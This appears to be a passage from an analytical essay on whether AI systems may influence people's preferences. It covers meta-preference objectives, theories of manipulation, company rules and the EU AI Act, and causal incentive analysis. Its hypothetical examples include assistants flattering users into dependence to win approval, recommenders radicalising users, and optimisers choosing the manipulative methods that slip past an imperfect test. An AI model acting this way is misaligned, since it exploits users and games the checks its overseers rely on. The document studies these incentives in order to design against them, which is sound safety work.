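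This account allows much more growth than approval in advance does, because Daniel doesn't have to know what he will come to value. Ammann presents it as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where children direct very little of the process. Her criterion would rule out a worthwhile change that nobody can safely interrupt halfway. She accepts that it will sometimes block good changes, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

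Bob's case is more troubling for this account. He can close the app whenever he likes, but after enough videos he no longer wants to, so the freedom to stop doesn't protect him. Christman's test has a similar difficulty, because the converted Bob may look back on the process with approval and think the videos showed him the truth. To discount his approval, someone has to show that the videos damaged his ability to reflect, which is close to the original question of whether they manipulated him.

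Designers could also ask people which changes they want and include the answers in the objective. If reward functions could score changes from one cognitive state to another, people could express meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences or about how those may change. Carroll and colleagues note that the existing model could express these if the world state contained a record of the person's cognitive state. One simple version adds a second term to initial reward:

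U = Σ [R_{θ₀}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_{θ₀}(θₜ, aₜ, θₜ₊₁)]

As before, R is the starting self's score for what the AI does. M is that self's score for the cognitive state each action leaves the person in and for how the action gets them there. The table shows invented scores for three people over five steps, with doing nothing scored as 0.

| Person and influence | R at each step | M at each step | Total | What the AI does |
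|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam finds coaching a nuisance but wants to lose his craving | −1 | +4 | 15 | coaches |
| Sam finds coaching a nuisance and is content to smoke | −1 | −4 | −25 | does nothing |
| A curious non-smoker would like free cigarettes but doesn't want to get hooked | +2 | −10 | −40 | does nothing |

Initial reward alone would have left both Sams without coaching and given the non-smoker his cigarettes. The extra term also helps when other activities compete with coaching. Under initial reward, film recommendations beat coaching even for the Sam who wants to quit. If he also gives +4 to each step that leaves him free of the craving, coaching wins by 30 to 15. (M scores every such step, not just the moment of quitting, because otherwise the assistant might let him relapse so that it could cure him again.)

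M also depends on the action aₜ, so Sam can give a high score to losing his craving through coaching and a very low one to losing it because the assistant terrified him. But he can only score methods he or the designer has thought of. Few people have opinions about most of the small changes a recommender might cause, and asking them about every video would exhaust them.

A person's meta-preferences can change too, and the designer would then need a further preference to judge that change, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences. When second-order preferences change as well, he thinks people can still assess the result as long as the two don't change in step. That is plausible for Sam, who may crave cigarettes for years while wishing he didn't, but less so for a religious or political conversion,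 which often changes both what people want and what they think they ought to want.

### Alice asks for help, then for fast food

The most practical test of endorsement is an explicit request, such as "help me quit" or "teach me to like opera". The person names the change, so the AI doesn't have to guess it from clicks or predict what an ideal self would want. A request also works for Callard's learner, who can ask for help with something she doesn't yet enjoy.

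A request specifies a goal but usually not a method. Someone who asks an assistant to teach her to like opera would expect it to explain the plots and start with accessible recordings, but probably not to make her ashamed of liking pop music. The assistant can reduce uncertainty about what she would accept by describing its plan first, so that she approves the method as well as the goal. This matters most for vague requests, such as Alice's wish to be healthier.

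In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect the autonomy of her present self.

If the assistant always follows Alice's latest instruction, she can't use it to protect herself from temptation, which was the point of her request. But if it always follows her first instruction, something she asked for while ill could restrict her for years after she recovers. A sensible rule has to depend on why she changed her mind.

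She may simply be tempted. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often plan to wait for a better outcome when both options are in the future, then choose the immediate reward when the moment comes. In a standard model of this, people discount everything that happens after today. Suppose Alice gives future effects half their full weight, the pleasure of fast food is worth 6 to her, and the later harm to her health is worth −10. Eating it tonight has a value of

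6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1

so she places the order. Eating it tomorrow has a value of

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2

so she wouldn't order it a day ahead. Her underlying values are the same in both calculations.

The assistant could therefore agree to lift the restriction, but only from the next day. If Alice is just tempted, she gains nothing from this and will probably leave the restriction in place. If she has come to worry less about her health and now puts the harm at −4, fast food is worth 4 to her tonight and 1 tomorrow, so she will still want the restriction lifted, and the assistant should lift it the next day.

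A delay can't show why Alice worries less. The numbers are the same whether her doctor gave her good news or the assistant spent months soothing her concerns, as it did in the version where it maximised her future satisfaction. If the assistant caused the change and she hadn't asked it to, her new request is poor evidence of what she would have wanted without its influence. Someone other than the assistant should then review what happened, especially if the assistant gains from her approval.

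The commitment also needs to end at some point. Ulysses needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas Alice's request covers all future orders. When she makes the request, an assistant could ask her to set an end date, perhaps three months away, and to list exceptions such as a friend's birthday. Renewing the request doesn't fully solve the problem if the assistant has influenced her in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about repeatedly relearning a user's preferences: once a system has converted Bob, he will ask it to carry on. When the date comes, the assistant could at least show Alice her original request and the reasons she gave for it.

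Whether Alice can withdraw early is a harder question. Carroll and colleagues discuss the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people enforce rules on themselves, often with someone else's help. They observe that an AI can commit itself to a plan more credibly than a person can, as long as the user can't switch it off. But most people would want an off switch for an assistant that was working to change their preferences. To keep that control, Alice has to accept a weaker commitment.

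The stakes are higher in psychiatry, where some patients with recurring illnesses sign directives, sometimes called Ulysses contracts, that authorise treatment during a later episode even if they refuse it then. Before overriding such a refusal, clinicians normally assess whether the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Alice hasn't lost that capacity by wanting a burger, so her assistant has a much weaker case for overruling her for long.

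It also matters whether the AI is refusing to help or still trying to change the person. If Alice's assistant declines to place the order, she can still phone the restaurant herself, so making her wait a day does her little harm. If Sam tells his assistant to stop coaching him, it should stop at once, even though he may lose some progress, because continuing would influence him against his expressed wishes. When he first asks for help, he could agree that the assistant will check with him the next morning, when the craving has passed, and start again only if he wants it to.

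Even a good system of requests will miss people who don't ask, as the Tennessee maths pupils often didn't. George has even less reason to ask about pottery. An assistant could mention a pottery class and let him decide, which would influence him only slightly. If he asked why he should bother, it would have to give him reasons.

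## Could an AI be allowed to influence people through their own reasoning?

If an assistant tells George that pottery might suit him because he likes working with his hands, it is trying to influence him, but he can weigh the reason and reject it. A reasoning test would allow this kind of influence, because it lets an AI change what people believe or want by giving them reasons they can assess, but not by bypassing or undermining their judgement. The test allows more than factual correction. For example, an assistant could argue that animal suffering matters more than a user had thought, and the user wouldn't have to approve of the change beforehand.

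To apply the test, designers need to know which kinds of influence respect a person's judgement. Philosophers have mostly worked on the opposite question of what makes influence manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

A traditional answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising, where an image appears too briefly for anyone to notice. It fits Shakespeare's Iago less well, because he plants a handkerchief belonging to Othello's wife as evidence that she is unfaithful, and Othello reasons his way to the false conclusion. Too much can also count as manipulation under this account, since a friendly smile influences people without any deliberation.

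In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle defines manipulating someone as trying to make their beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of certain ideals. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him a false belief and a jealousy that doesn't fit the facts. Frightening a smoker with the truth about lung cancer isn't manipulation if the fear suits the danger. Noggle uses the influencer's own ideals, so a preacher who sincerely thinks everyone should live in terror of hell isn't manipulating the children he terrifies. Using the correct ideals instead would avoid this problem, but designers would then have to decide how much fear or shame is correct, which is the kind of decision influence-blocking objectives were meant to spare them.

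In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation is then a matter of degree, so an AI's objective could penalize it in proportion. But how much reflection is sufficient depends on the decision. Few people would object to shouting "Stop!" at someone who is stepping in front of a bus, though it engages almost no reflection. A lender offering a large loan, however, should leave the borrower plenty of time to think. A designer would have to set the required amount of reflection for each kind of decision.

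The philosopher Michael Klenk judges whether influence is manipulative by why the influencer chose the method. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something and doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to that person. Suppose a salesman gives a customer a sound argument only because it closes sales, and would have used flattery if that had worked better. On Klenk's account, he is a manipulator, even though the customer could check the argument.

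That is useful for thinking about training, though it seems harsh as a verdict on one conversation. A system trained to maximise sign-ups selects whatever produces them, so it is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense even if all its messages are accurate. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that an interaction can influence someone without any human intending it to. He also argues that persuasion for good ends, such as healthier behaviour, can still use manipulative means. Sam's assistant therefore can't justify its methods just by showing that he is better off without cigarettes.

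### When a nudge gives a reason

Nudges are hard to classify under any of these accounts, because they steer people without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. An employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, or a doctor might mention how many patients survive an operation instead of how many die. Critics often say these methods exploit inertia and bias.

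Neil Levy argues instead in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that many nudges work by giving people reasons. A default can act as a recommendation, since it suggests that someone who knows about pensions thinks the scheme suits most employees. Similarly, a doctor who chooses to mention survival may be hinting that the operation is a good option, and a patient could reasonably take the hint. If Levy is right, people can respond to evidence without consciously thinking it through, and an objective that blocked every default and choice of wording would block some evidence.

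A dishonest company can use the same methods, for example by adding expensive insurance to every order by default. On Levy's account, this can count as a misleading recommendation, which is wrong for much the same reason as a lie. But then the recommender's honesty and knowledge matter more than the method, and people can't see either in the nudge itself.

To check whether people are treating a default as a recommendation, researchers can tell them that nobody with relevant knowledge chose it. A reasonable person should then ignore the default. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, found that defaults still affected people's choices about end-of-life care after the researchers had told them about the default. This suggests that inertia explains part of the effect, at least for unfamiliar decisions. Levy's argument probably holds for some nudges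 and some people, so designers can't assume that all nudges work through people's reasoning, or that none do.

### Keeping one path and cutting the others

A designer who has chosen an account could build it into an objective by adapting the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues propose for protecting preferences. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They cite a theorem that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from the system's action, through that variable, to its reward, so removing every such path removes the incentive.

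For a reasoning test, the designer would keep the path

message → evidence → belief → choice

and cut paths that reach the choice in other ways, such as

message → fear → choice

The objective would then score a message m by

U(m) = E[V(C(e_m, n_m̄))]

Here e_m is the evidence the person gets from the message, and n_m̄ is everything else that affects the choice, such as mood and habit, as it would have been under a default message m̄. C is the resulting choice, and V is its value. The assistant gets credit for how its evidence affects the choice, but not for how it affects the person's mood.

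For example, Sam's assistant might send him evidence about smoking, a frightening photograph of a diseased lung, or both. The table gives invented probabilities that he then signs up for a course on quitting.

| | No photograph | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 20% | 40% |
| Sound evidence | 35% | 70% |

If signing up is worth 1 and the default is to send neither the evidence nor the photograph, sending the evidence scores 0.35 with or without the photograph. Sending only the photograph scores 0.20, the same as sending nothing. The assistant therefore gains nothing by frightening Sam. It has no reason to avoid frightening him either, so it might still send the photograph if pictures helped with something else, such as getting him to open its messages.

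If the designer instead forbade any message that changes Sam's mood, the rule would also block accurate information about lung cancer, which is frightening. It would be better to allow fear that results from Sam learning and believing a fact, and block only fear that comes directly from the picture. But Sam doesn't have two separate fears for the designer to measure.

The effects in the table are also not additive. The evidence alone raises the chance by 15 percentage points and the photograph alone by 20, but together they raise it by 50, so the other 15 points come from the combination. Perhaps the photograph made Sam read the evidence properly, which sounds like help with reasoning. Or perhaps it frightened him so much that the evidence seemed stronger than it was. The table is the same in both cases, and those 15 points earn no credit under the formula in either.

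Farquhar and colleagues use a result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to describe a general form of this problem. Experiments can't isolate the effect along the chosen paths if some variable responds to the action and then affects the outcome through both a path the designer keeps and one the designer cuts. Sam's understanding of the message is such a variable because it affects both his beliefs and his fear. Researchers can vary what they send him, but they can't make his beliefs respond as if he understood the message while his fear responds as if he didn't.

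Designers can get further with a simulation, where they can specify how each part of a person's mind responds. Farquhar and colleagues add that even an inaccurate estimate of the default removes the incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. That helps if the aim is only to stop rewarding fear, but it helps much less with deciding whether a particular message respected Sam's judgement, since designers can use a simulation to tell only if its model of Sam is right.

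### What would show that someone is reasoning?

To test whether people assess an argument, psychologists can vary its quality. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told some students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam the next year, and others that it might do so in ten years. Each student heard either strong or weak arguments for it, attributed to either an expert commission or a class at a local high school. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the exam might affect the students themselves, while the source's expertise mattered more when the exam was ten years away.

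Researchers could test an AI in the same way, by giving people sound and unsound evidence in the same style, then sound evidence in different styles. If people accept the unsound evidence as readily as the sound evidence, they probably aren't assessing it. Researchers could also announce that a study was wrong and see whether people who had relied on it change their minds. But information often continues to influence people after it has been corrected, so if they don't change their minds, that doesn't prove anyone manipulated them.

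These tests give group averages, which can show that a style of message tends to weaken judgement, but not whether it weakened Sam's, because nobody can observe how he would have reacted to a different first message. Relying on an expert also isn't always poor reasoning. For the students whose exam was ten years away, trusting the commission may have been a sensible way to save effort.

### What current rules allow

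AI companies also use ordinary language to write rules about influence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its model Claude, is closest to the first account. It describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, or use self-interest to convince people that a claim is true. Claude could tell Sam how much money he would save by quitting smoking, since that is a reason to quit, but it couldn't offer him a reward for believing that smoking is dangerous, since the reward isn't evidence of the danger.

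The constitution also restricts influence that isn't manipulative. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a model that talks to so many people could affect society far more than one person doing the same thing, and not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Claude could therefore discuss animal suffering with a user who raised the subject. It probably wouldn't bring it up when someone asked for a beef recipe, so some people who might have welcomed the argument will never hear it.

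A transcript could show a breach of these rules if it contained a misleading claim or an appeal to a known bias. Under the constitution, it's also a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out. Researchers could explain Claude's method to users afterwards and record their reactions. But the converted Bob might not mind, while Sam might be annoyed to learn that an honest coach had planned its encouragement. The reasoning that Claude writes before it answers could also provide evidence. Anthropic wants this reasoning to reflect what drives the answer, so a written plan to exploit Sam's loneliness would be strong evidence of a breach. The lack of such a plan would prove much less, since Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

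An article in Lawfare criticises the constitution for treating the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern, an outlook the article associates with rich Western democracies. The criticism applies to any test of whether influence works through a person's own reasoning. People who think values properly come from a family or a religious community may see little wrong with influence that doesn't pass through individual deliberation.

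OpenAI puts more emphasis on whose purposes the influence serves. The *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said it aimed not to steer users with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models shouldn't pursue this goal autonomously. These rules don't authorize a model to improve users' values on its own initiative. But if Sam asks for coaching, the model can help, because under the *Model Spec*, models should follow users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

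An agenda is hard to detect in one conversation, so researchers would have to compare many. They might find, for example, that a model regularly gave the best arguments for one side of the minimum wage debate and the worst for the other. This would be evidence of steering even if every statement were true. The commitment on manipulation is harder to enforce because it doesn't define the term, so investigators would need to borrow a definition. A single breach also wouldn't show that OpenAI had abandoned the rule, since the company says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

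*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. It also separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. An assistant that manipulated Sam into quitting would harm him through the process, even though the outcome was good. Rational persuasion can also lead to bad outcomes, so the paper doesn't treat it as automatically safe.

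The paper lists mechanisms that testers can look for in a model's outputs, such as building rapport and personalising messages. But these also have innocent uses. Praise can be flattery, or a fair response to Sam's first week without a cigarette. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers a much more extreme danger, which is that people could misuse models to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The relevant evidence there is what a model is capable of, so testers don't have to wait for it to manipulate anyone.

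Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and leads them to a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent, because the ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

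To show a breach of Article 5, a regulator would need evidence of the technique, the impaired decision and the harm. An experiment that compared people's decisions with and without the technique could help show the impairment, much like the comparison Carroll and colleagues make with inaction. Changing someone's preferences isn't enough to breach Article 5, so a recommender could give Bob a passion for pop music without breaching it.

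Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, lawful persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as people get accurate information and can make their own choice. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. So EU law could permit a method that Anthropic's rules forbid, because the law aims to prevent serious harm, while Anthropic's rules apply even when the influence does the person good.

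### Emotions that fit the facts

Both the constitution and the Commission's guidelines allow emotional appeals, which seems right. Someone who felt nothing on learning that smoking might kill them wouldn't be reasoning better than someone who was worried. One way to check an emotional appeal is to ask whether the feeling would change if the facts did. If Sam's fear would fade on learning that the risk was tiny, it is probably a response to the danger. But if the photograph would be just as frightening to someone who had smoked one cigarette at a party, too much of the fear comes from the picture itself.

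Comfort can also pass this test. In Anthropic's example, a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have saved the pet if that isn't true. It could say that things are clearer in hindsight, and that the grief shows how much the owner cared. Both remarks are meant to change how the owner feels, but the owner can judge whether they are true.

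An emotion can fit the facts and still be too strong for clear thought. Causing it would then not be wrong on Noggle's account, but it might be on Sunstein's. For a decision as reversible as joining a quit-smoking course, it probably doesn't matter much. If Sam were about to pay thousands of pounds for private treatment, the assistant should encourage him to wait until he had calmed down.

### Drugs and habits don't give reasons

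Some smokers quit with the help of varenicline, a drug that reduces craving by acting on nicotine receptors in the brain, without persuading them of anything. Habit training also works mostly without argument. If Sam goes for a walk every time he wants a cigarette, the urge may weaken without his learning any new reason to quit. A rule that allowed an AI to influence people only through their own reasoning would therefore forbid two useful ways of helping him.

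It makes more sense to apply the test to the decision to start treatment. The causal path would then be

message → evidence → belief → choice → treatment → weaker craving

The whole path can be allowed because Sam chooses the treatment before it begins. An assistant could explain the options, let him choose and then remind him to take his walks. It couldn't secretly train the habit, because that would change his cravings without going through his choice. Similarly, the AI Act's preamble states that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as those on explicit consent.

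The reasoning test can show that Sam chose the treatment properly, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if he changes his mind that evening. Designers still need the endorsement test and its rules for withdrawing a request to settle that.

### Children who can't yet assess reasons

A parent has to teach a two-year-old to stay away from the stove before the child understands burns. Much of upbringing works through praise, repetition and trust, which help build the ability to reason that the test depends on. An AI that could influence children only by giving them reasons they could assess would be a poor teacher for the youngest.

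It would be better to judge teaching by whether it leaves children more able to question what they have learned, including the teaching itself, than by whether they will be able to assess the reasons for it later. The rule about the stove passes the second test easily, since an older child can find out why it was a good one. But the preacher's pupils may also come to accept the reasons for their terror if he has taught them that doubt is wicked. Researchers could check whether pupils can question their teaching by giving older ones good evidence against something their tutor had taught them and seeing whether they took it seriously. However, they would get the results years after the tutor had done its work.

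Current rules give children extra protection but don't specify how an AI may shape their values. The EU's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities includes vulnerabilities due to age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. For younger children, parents and schools usually decide what a tutor should teach. Leaving that decision to them seems safer than letting the tutor's developer choose, although parents can also indoctrinate their children.

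### Forty true arguments in a minute

An AI may give a person more arguments than they have time to assess, even if they could assess any one of them. Suppose an assistant gives a voter forty arguments for a new tax, all true and unemotional, and each would take three minutes to check. Checking them all would take two hours, but the voter will probably read the list in a few minutes and come away impressed. Every argument would still pass a test for falsehood or emotional appeal that was applied to one argument at a time.

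The length of the list may tell the voter very little. Suppose the assistant could find forty impressive arguments 95 per cent of the time if the tax were a good idea, and 90 per cent of the time if it were a bad one. A voter who began at 50 per cent confidence and hadn't checked any of the arguments should end up at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

A voter who became 80 per cent confident would be treating the AI's skill at finding arguments as evidence about the tax. The AI could reduce this risk by giving the three or four most important considerations on each side and leaving the rest for anyone who wants them, though selecting arguments, like selecting facts, has its own risks.

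It would be too strict to require people to check everything for themselves. Patients rely on doctors, and hardly anyone verifies an encyclopedia. Anthropic's constitution accepts this kind of dependence on AI if the AI is reliable and people's trust responds to that reliability. On this view, the voter doesn't have to check forty arguments if she has good grounds for trusting the assistant on tax policy, such as a public record of how often it has been right or an independent audit of its political balance. She must also be willing to stop trusting it if that record gets worse.

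## Do these exceptions bring back the incentive to manipulate?

The exceptions for beliefs, endorsement and reasoning all let an AI change people if the change passes a test. If passing the test raises a system's score, training favours any behaviour that passes it, and manipulating the person may be the easiest way to pass. An exception for good influence could then restore the incentive to manipulate that designers were trying to remove.

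### Following the arrows to the reward

The arrow diagrams behind path-specific objectives, called causal influence diagrams, make it easier to see where such an incentive comes from. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that when a system makes a single decision, a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when the arrows lead

decision → X → reward

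with or without other variables along the way.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Going online affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it, even though it matters for the test results, because the decision doesn't affect illness. *Incentives from a causal perspective* has a similar example, in which a Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass but can't.

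In symbols, a system has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation it could face and some alternative decision d for which

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward. The left-hand side keeps the system's actual decision and changes only X, together with whatever X affects. If that makes a difference to the expected reward, the system's effect on X is one of the ways in which it earns its reward.

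Arrows in a diagram don't have numbers attached, so the theorem only establishes whether an incentive is possible. There is no incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are, and a path produces one only for some numbers. If going online left attendance unchanged, for example, the lecturer would have no incentive to use it for that purpose.

Everitt and colleagues define this kind of incentive narrowly, counting only changes that the system uses as a means of getting reward. Carroll and colleagues' definition also includes side effects. The objection that exceptions bring back manipulation is about influence as a means, so the narrower definition fits it.

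### Approval as a source of reward

Suppose an assistant earns a point if Sam, the smoker from the earlier examples, approves a month later of how it has treated him. The diagram now contains the path

assistant's action → Sam's state of mind → Sam's approval → reward

so the assistant can have an incentive to control both his state of mind and his approval. The table gives invented results for four ways of treating him.

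| Method | Chance that Sam approves a month later | Chance that he has quit a month later | Minutes a day he spends with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Coach him honestly | 70% | 30% | 5 |
| Flatter him until he depends on it | 90% | 15% | 40 |
| Terrify him | 40% | 35% | 10 |

An assistant that earns points for Sam's approval flatters him, even if it has no wish to harm him, because flattery is the most reliable way to get that approval.

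The assistant still has an incentive to influence Sam's approval when approval is a condition for keeping its reward instead of a reward itself. Suppose the assistant earns a point for every minute Sam spends with it, but loses all its points if he later disapproves. If his approval doesn't depend on how many minutes he spends, flattery earns 0.9 × 40 = 36 points a day on average, and honest coaching earns 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Approval earns no points by itself, but the assistant needs it to keep the points it gets for Sam's time.

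Farquhar and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which even a well-specified reward may be unenforceable if the system can modify the thing that is supposed to penalise it. They have in mind a machine that tampers with the hardware that computes its reward, but a person's later judgement can fail in the same way, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist he no longer objects to the change.

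The exceptions for beliefs and for reasoning have similar weaknesses. If a system earns a point each time it corrects one of Sam's mistakes, it gains when he forgets and needs correcting again. If it earns a point when a quiz shows that he understood its reasons, it gains by coaching him for the quiz. Rewarding it for persuading him with evidence gives it a reason to find evidence for whichever choice brings it the most reward. A shop's assistant could sell many unnecessary vitamins that way without saying anything false.

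Ratings that people give in hindsight also give the assistant a reason to manipulate them, because it can raise its score by changing people so that they approve of what it did. Carroll and colleagues describe scoring everything by the preferences a person ends up with as "carte blanche" for influence. Outside evaluators are harder to win over, since the assistant isn't trying to change them directly, but it still gains by shaping what they see.

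### George approves three hobbies

If the system asks for approval before it acts, its action can't affect whether the person approves, as long as it doesn't influence the person while asking. What the assistant does today can't change the answer Sam gave yesterday. But its action may still affect the reward through Sam's changed preferences, in ways that don't depend on that answer.

Suppose George tells a recommender that he would be happy to develop an interest in pottery, chess or collecting trading cards, and that he likes the idea of pottery best. The recommender earns a point for each click, so the diagram contains

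recommendation → George's interests → George's clicks → reward

George has approved becoming interested in pottery, chess or trading cards. Pottery would bring in 1 click a week because it takes him away from his screen, chess would bring in 5, and trading cards would bring in 12 because there are so many videos of people opening packets. The recommender therefore gets him interested in trading cards. It can't get him interested in conspiracy theories, which he hasn't approved, but it still chooses among the approved changes by how many clicks they would bring in.

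George may have no complaint, since he received something he had said he would welcome. That seems right for a short list of harmless hobbies, but it is less convincing when the permission is vague, as when someone asks an assistant to make him more confident. Many changes would fit that request, including some that leave him arrogant or unable to make a decision without the assistant. A system that earns more from dependent users has an incentive to produce that dependence.

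The designer could instead reward the recommender according to how much George, at the start, wanted each change. Pottery would then get the highest reward. But this objective also has a path through George's interests to the reward, as does any other objective that rewards changing them. The theorem applies whether or not George wants the change. A designer who rewards good influence therefore can't avoid creating an influence incentive, and has to make sure it favours the right changes.

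### Nine manipulative methods in a thousand

Even a fairly accurate test can fail badly when a system is searching for the method with the highest reward. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 ways to change someone's mind, of which 100 are legitimate and 900 are manipulative. All the legitimate ones pass the test, but so do 1 per cent of the manipulative ones, or 9. An assistant that chose at random from the 109 that pass would manipulate people about 8 per cent of the time.

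An optimiser picks the method that scores highest on its objective rather than choosing at random, so if the manipulative methods score higher than the legitimate ones, it uses a manipulative method every time. The rate of manipulation then rises from 8 per cent to 100 per cent, even though the test is as accurate as before. This would happen even if only one such manipulative method had passed the test.

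Manipulation doesn't have to be reliably more profitable for this to happen. Suppose each of the nine has only a one in ten chance of paying more than every legitimate method, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61 per cent

so the assistant is still more likely to manipulate people than not.

A better test helps, but the accuracy it needs depends on how many methods the assistant can search. If every manipulative method scores higher than every legitimate one, the test has to reject all 900 manipulative methods. For a 90 per cent chance of that, it could pass only about one manipulative method in 8,500, assuming its errors are independent. With 9,000 manipulative methods, the limit would be about one in 85,000. An ordinary audit might not reveal the danger, because the original test would catch 99 per cent of manipulative methods chosen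 at random.

The same selection can also reduce manipulation. If the best legitimate method brings more reward than any of the nine manipulative ones, an optimiser always chooses it, and the rate of manipulation falls from 8 per cent to zero. The reward from each method therefore matters at least as much as the accuracy of the test.

### Permission without payment

Designers can decide separately whether to permit a kind of influence and whether to reward it, meaning whether the system's score rises because the person has changed. Most parents would feel very differently about a school that lets teachers discuss religion with pupils and one that also pays them a bonus for each conversion.

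One reply to the charge against exceptions is therefore to permit influence but give the system no credit for it. The test decides which changes the system may cause, and the rest of the objective excludes any gain from them. The recommender could tell George about pottery but would get no credit for clicks that came from his new interests. The path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues propose work this way if the designer treats George's interests as delicate.

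This reply answers the original objection well, because it removes the path through which the system benefited from manipulation. If the test wrongly passes nine manipulative methods, the system has no reason to prefer them for their effect on the person, though it might still choose one for another reason, such as speed.

Side effects are a more serious difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues consider a case where the content that is most interesting, by a user's current view of the world, would also radicalise them. A recommender that earned points only for interesting the user as they are now would still radicalise them, because it would earn points for showing the videos that changed their views, even though it earned none for the change itself.

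A system can also make use of a change it caused by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the path-specific agent in their ice-cream example a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake and then deliberately took the short route. Its average reward rose to 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that made no mistakes. They think it is often right for an agent to adapt like this, which seems sensible for ice cream. But if a recommender accidentally gave Bob a taste for conspiracy videos, it would treat that taste as his new starting point and keep serving them.

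Another way to withhold credit is to ensure that a system never benefits from its own effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that if it shifts one group's tastes, another recommender gets the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it if recommenders eventually return to groups they have already served. In their simulation, swapping slowed the drift in users' preferences at first, but the drift later became larger. Swapping also made the recommenders more accurate, and the simulated users came to like whatever an accurate recommender kept showing them.

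The designer has to withhold credit for changed preferences at every stage where someone selects among systems. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation periodically copied the best recommenders and discarded the worst, using a score that excluded any benefit from changed preferences. A company might exclude that benefit throughout training and then undo the safeguard by building ten versions of an assistant and releasing the one that keeps users longest. If one version happened to make people dependent on it, the company would probably choose that one, even though training had never rewarded dependence.

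This reply removes the incentive to search for better ways to help. An assistant that gets no credit for helping Sam quit has no reason to work out which kind of coaching suits him, and may work instead on something that does earn credit. The Taipei trial of a Python tutor suggests that this loss can be modest, and for many uses it seems acceptable. It would be serious in addiction treatment, where the best method may differ greatly from person to person and nobody knows it in advance.

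### Paying for results that someone else measures

If designers want to reward a change, they can reward a result that doesn't depend on the person's opinion of it. A tutor could earn points when its pupils pass an exam that somebody else sets and marks, and Sam's assistant could earn points when a laboratory finds no sign of nicotine in his saliva. The path to the reward still runs through the person, so the influence incentive remains. But making Sam fond of the assistant can't improve the laboratory result unless it also gets him to stop smoking or to cheat.

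This should change which methods work best. Deceiving a pupil about algebra rarely helps them solve equations, so the best way to raise exam marks is probably one of the hundred legitimate methods, and the nine that the test wrongly allows do much less damage.

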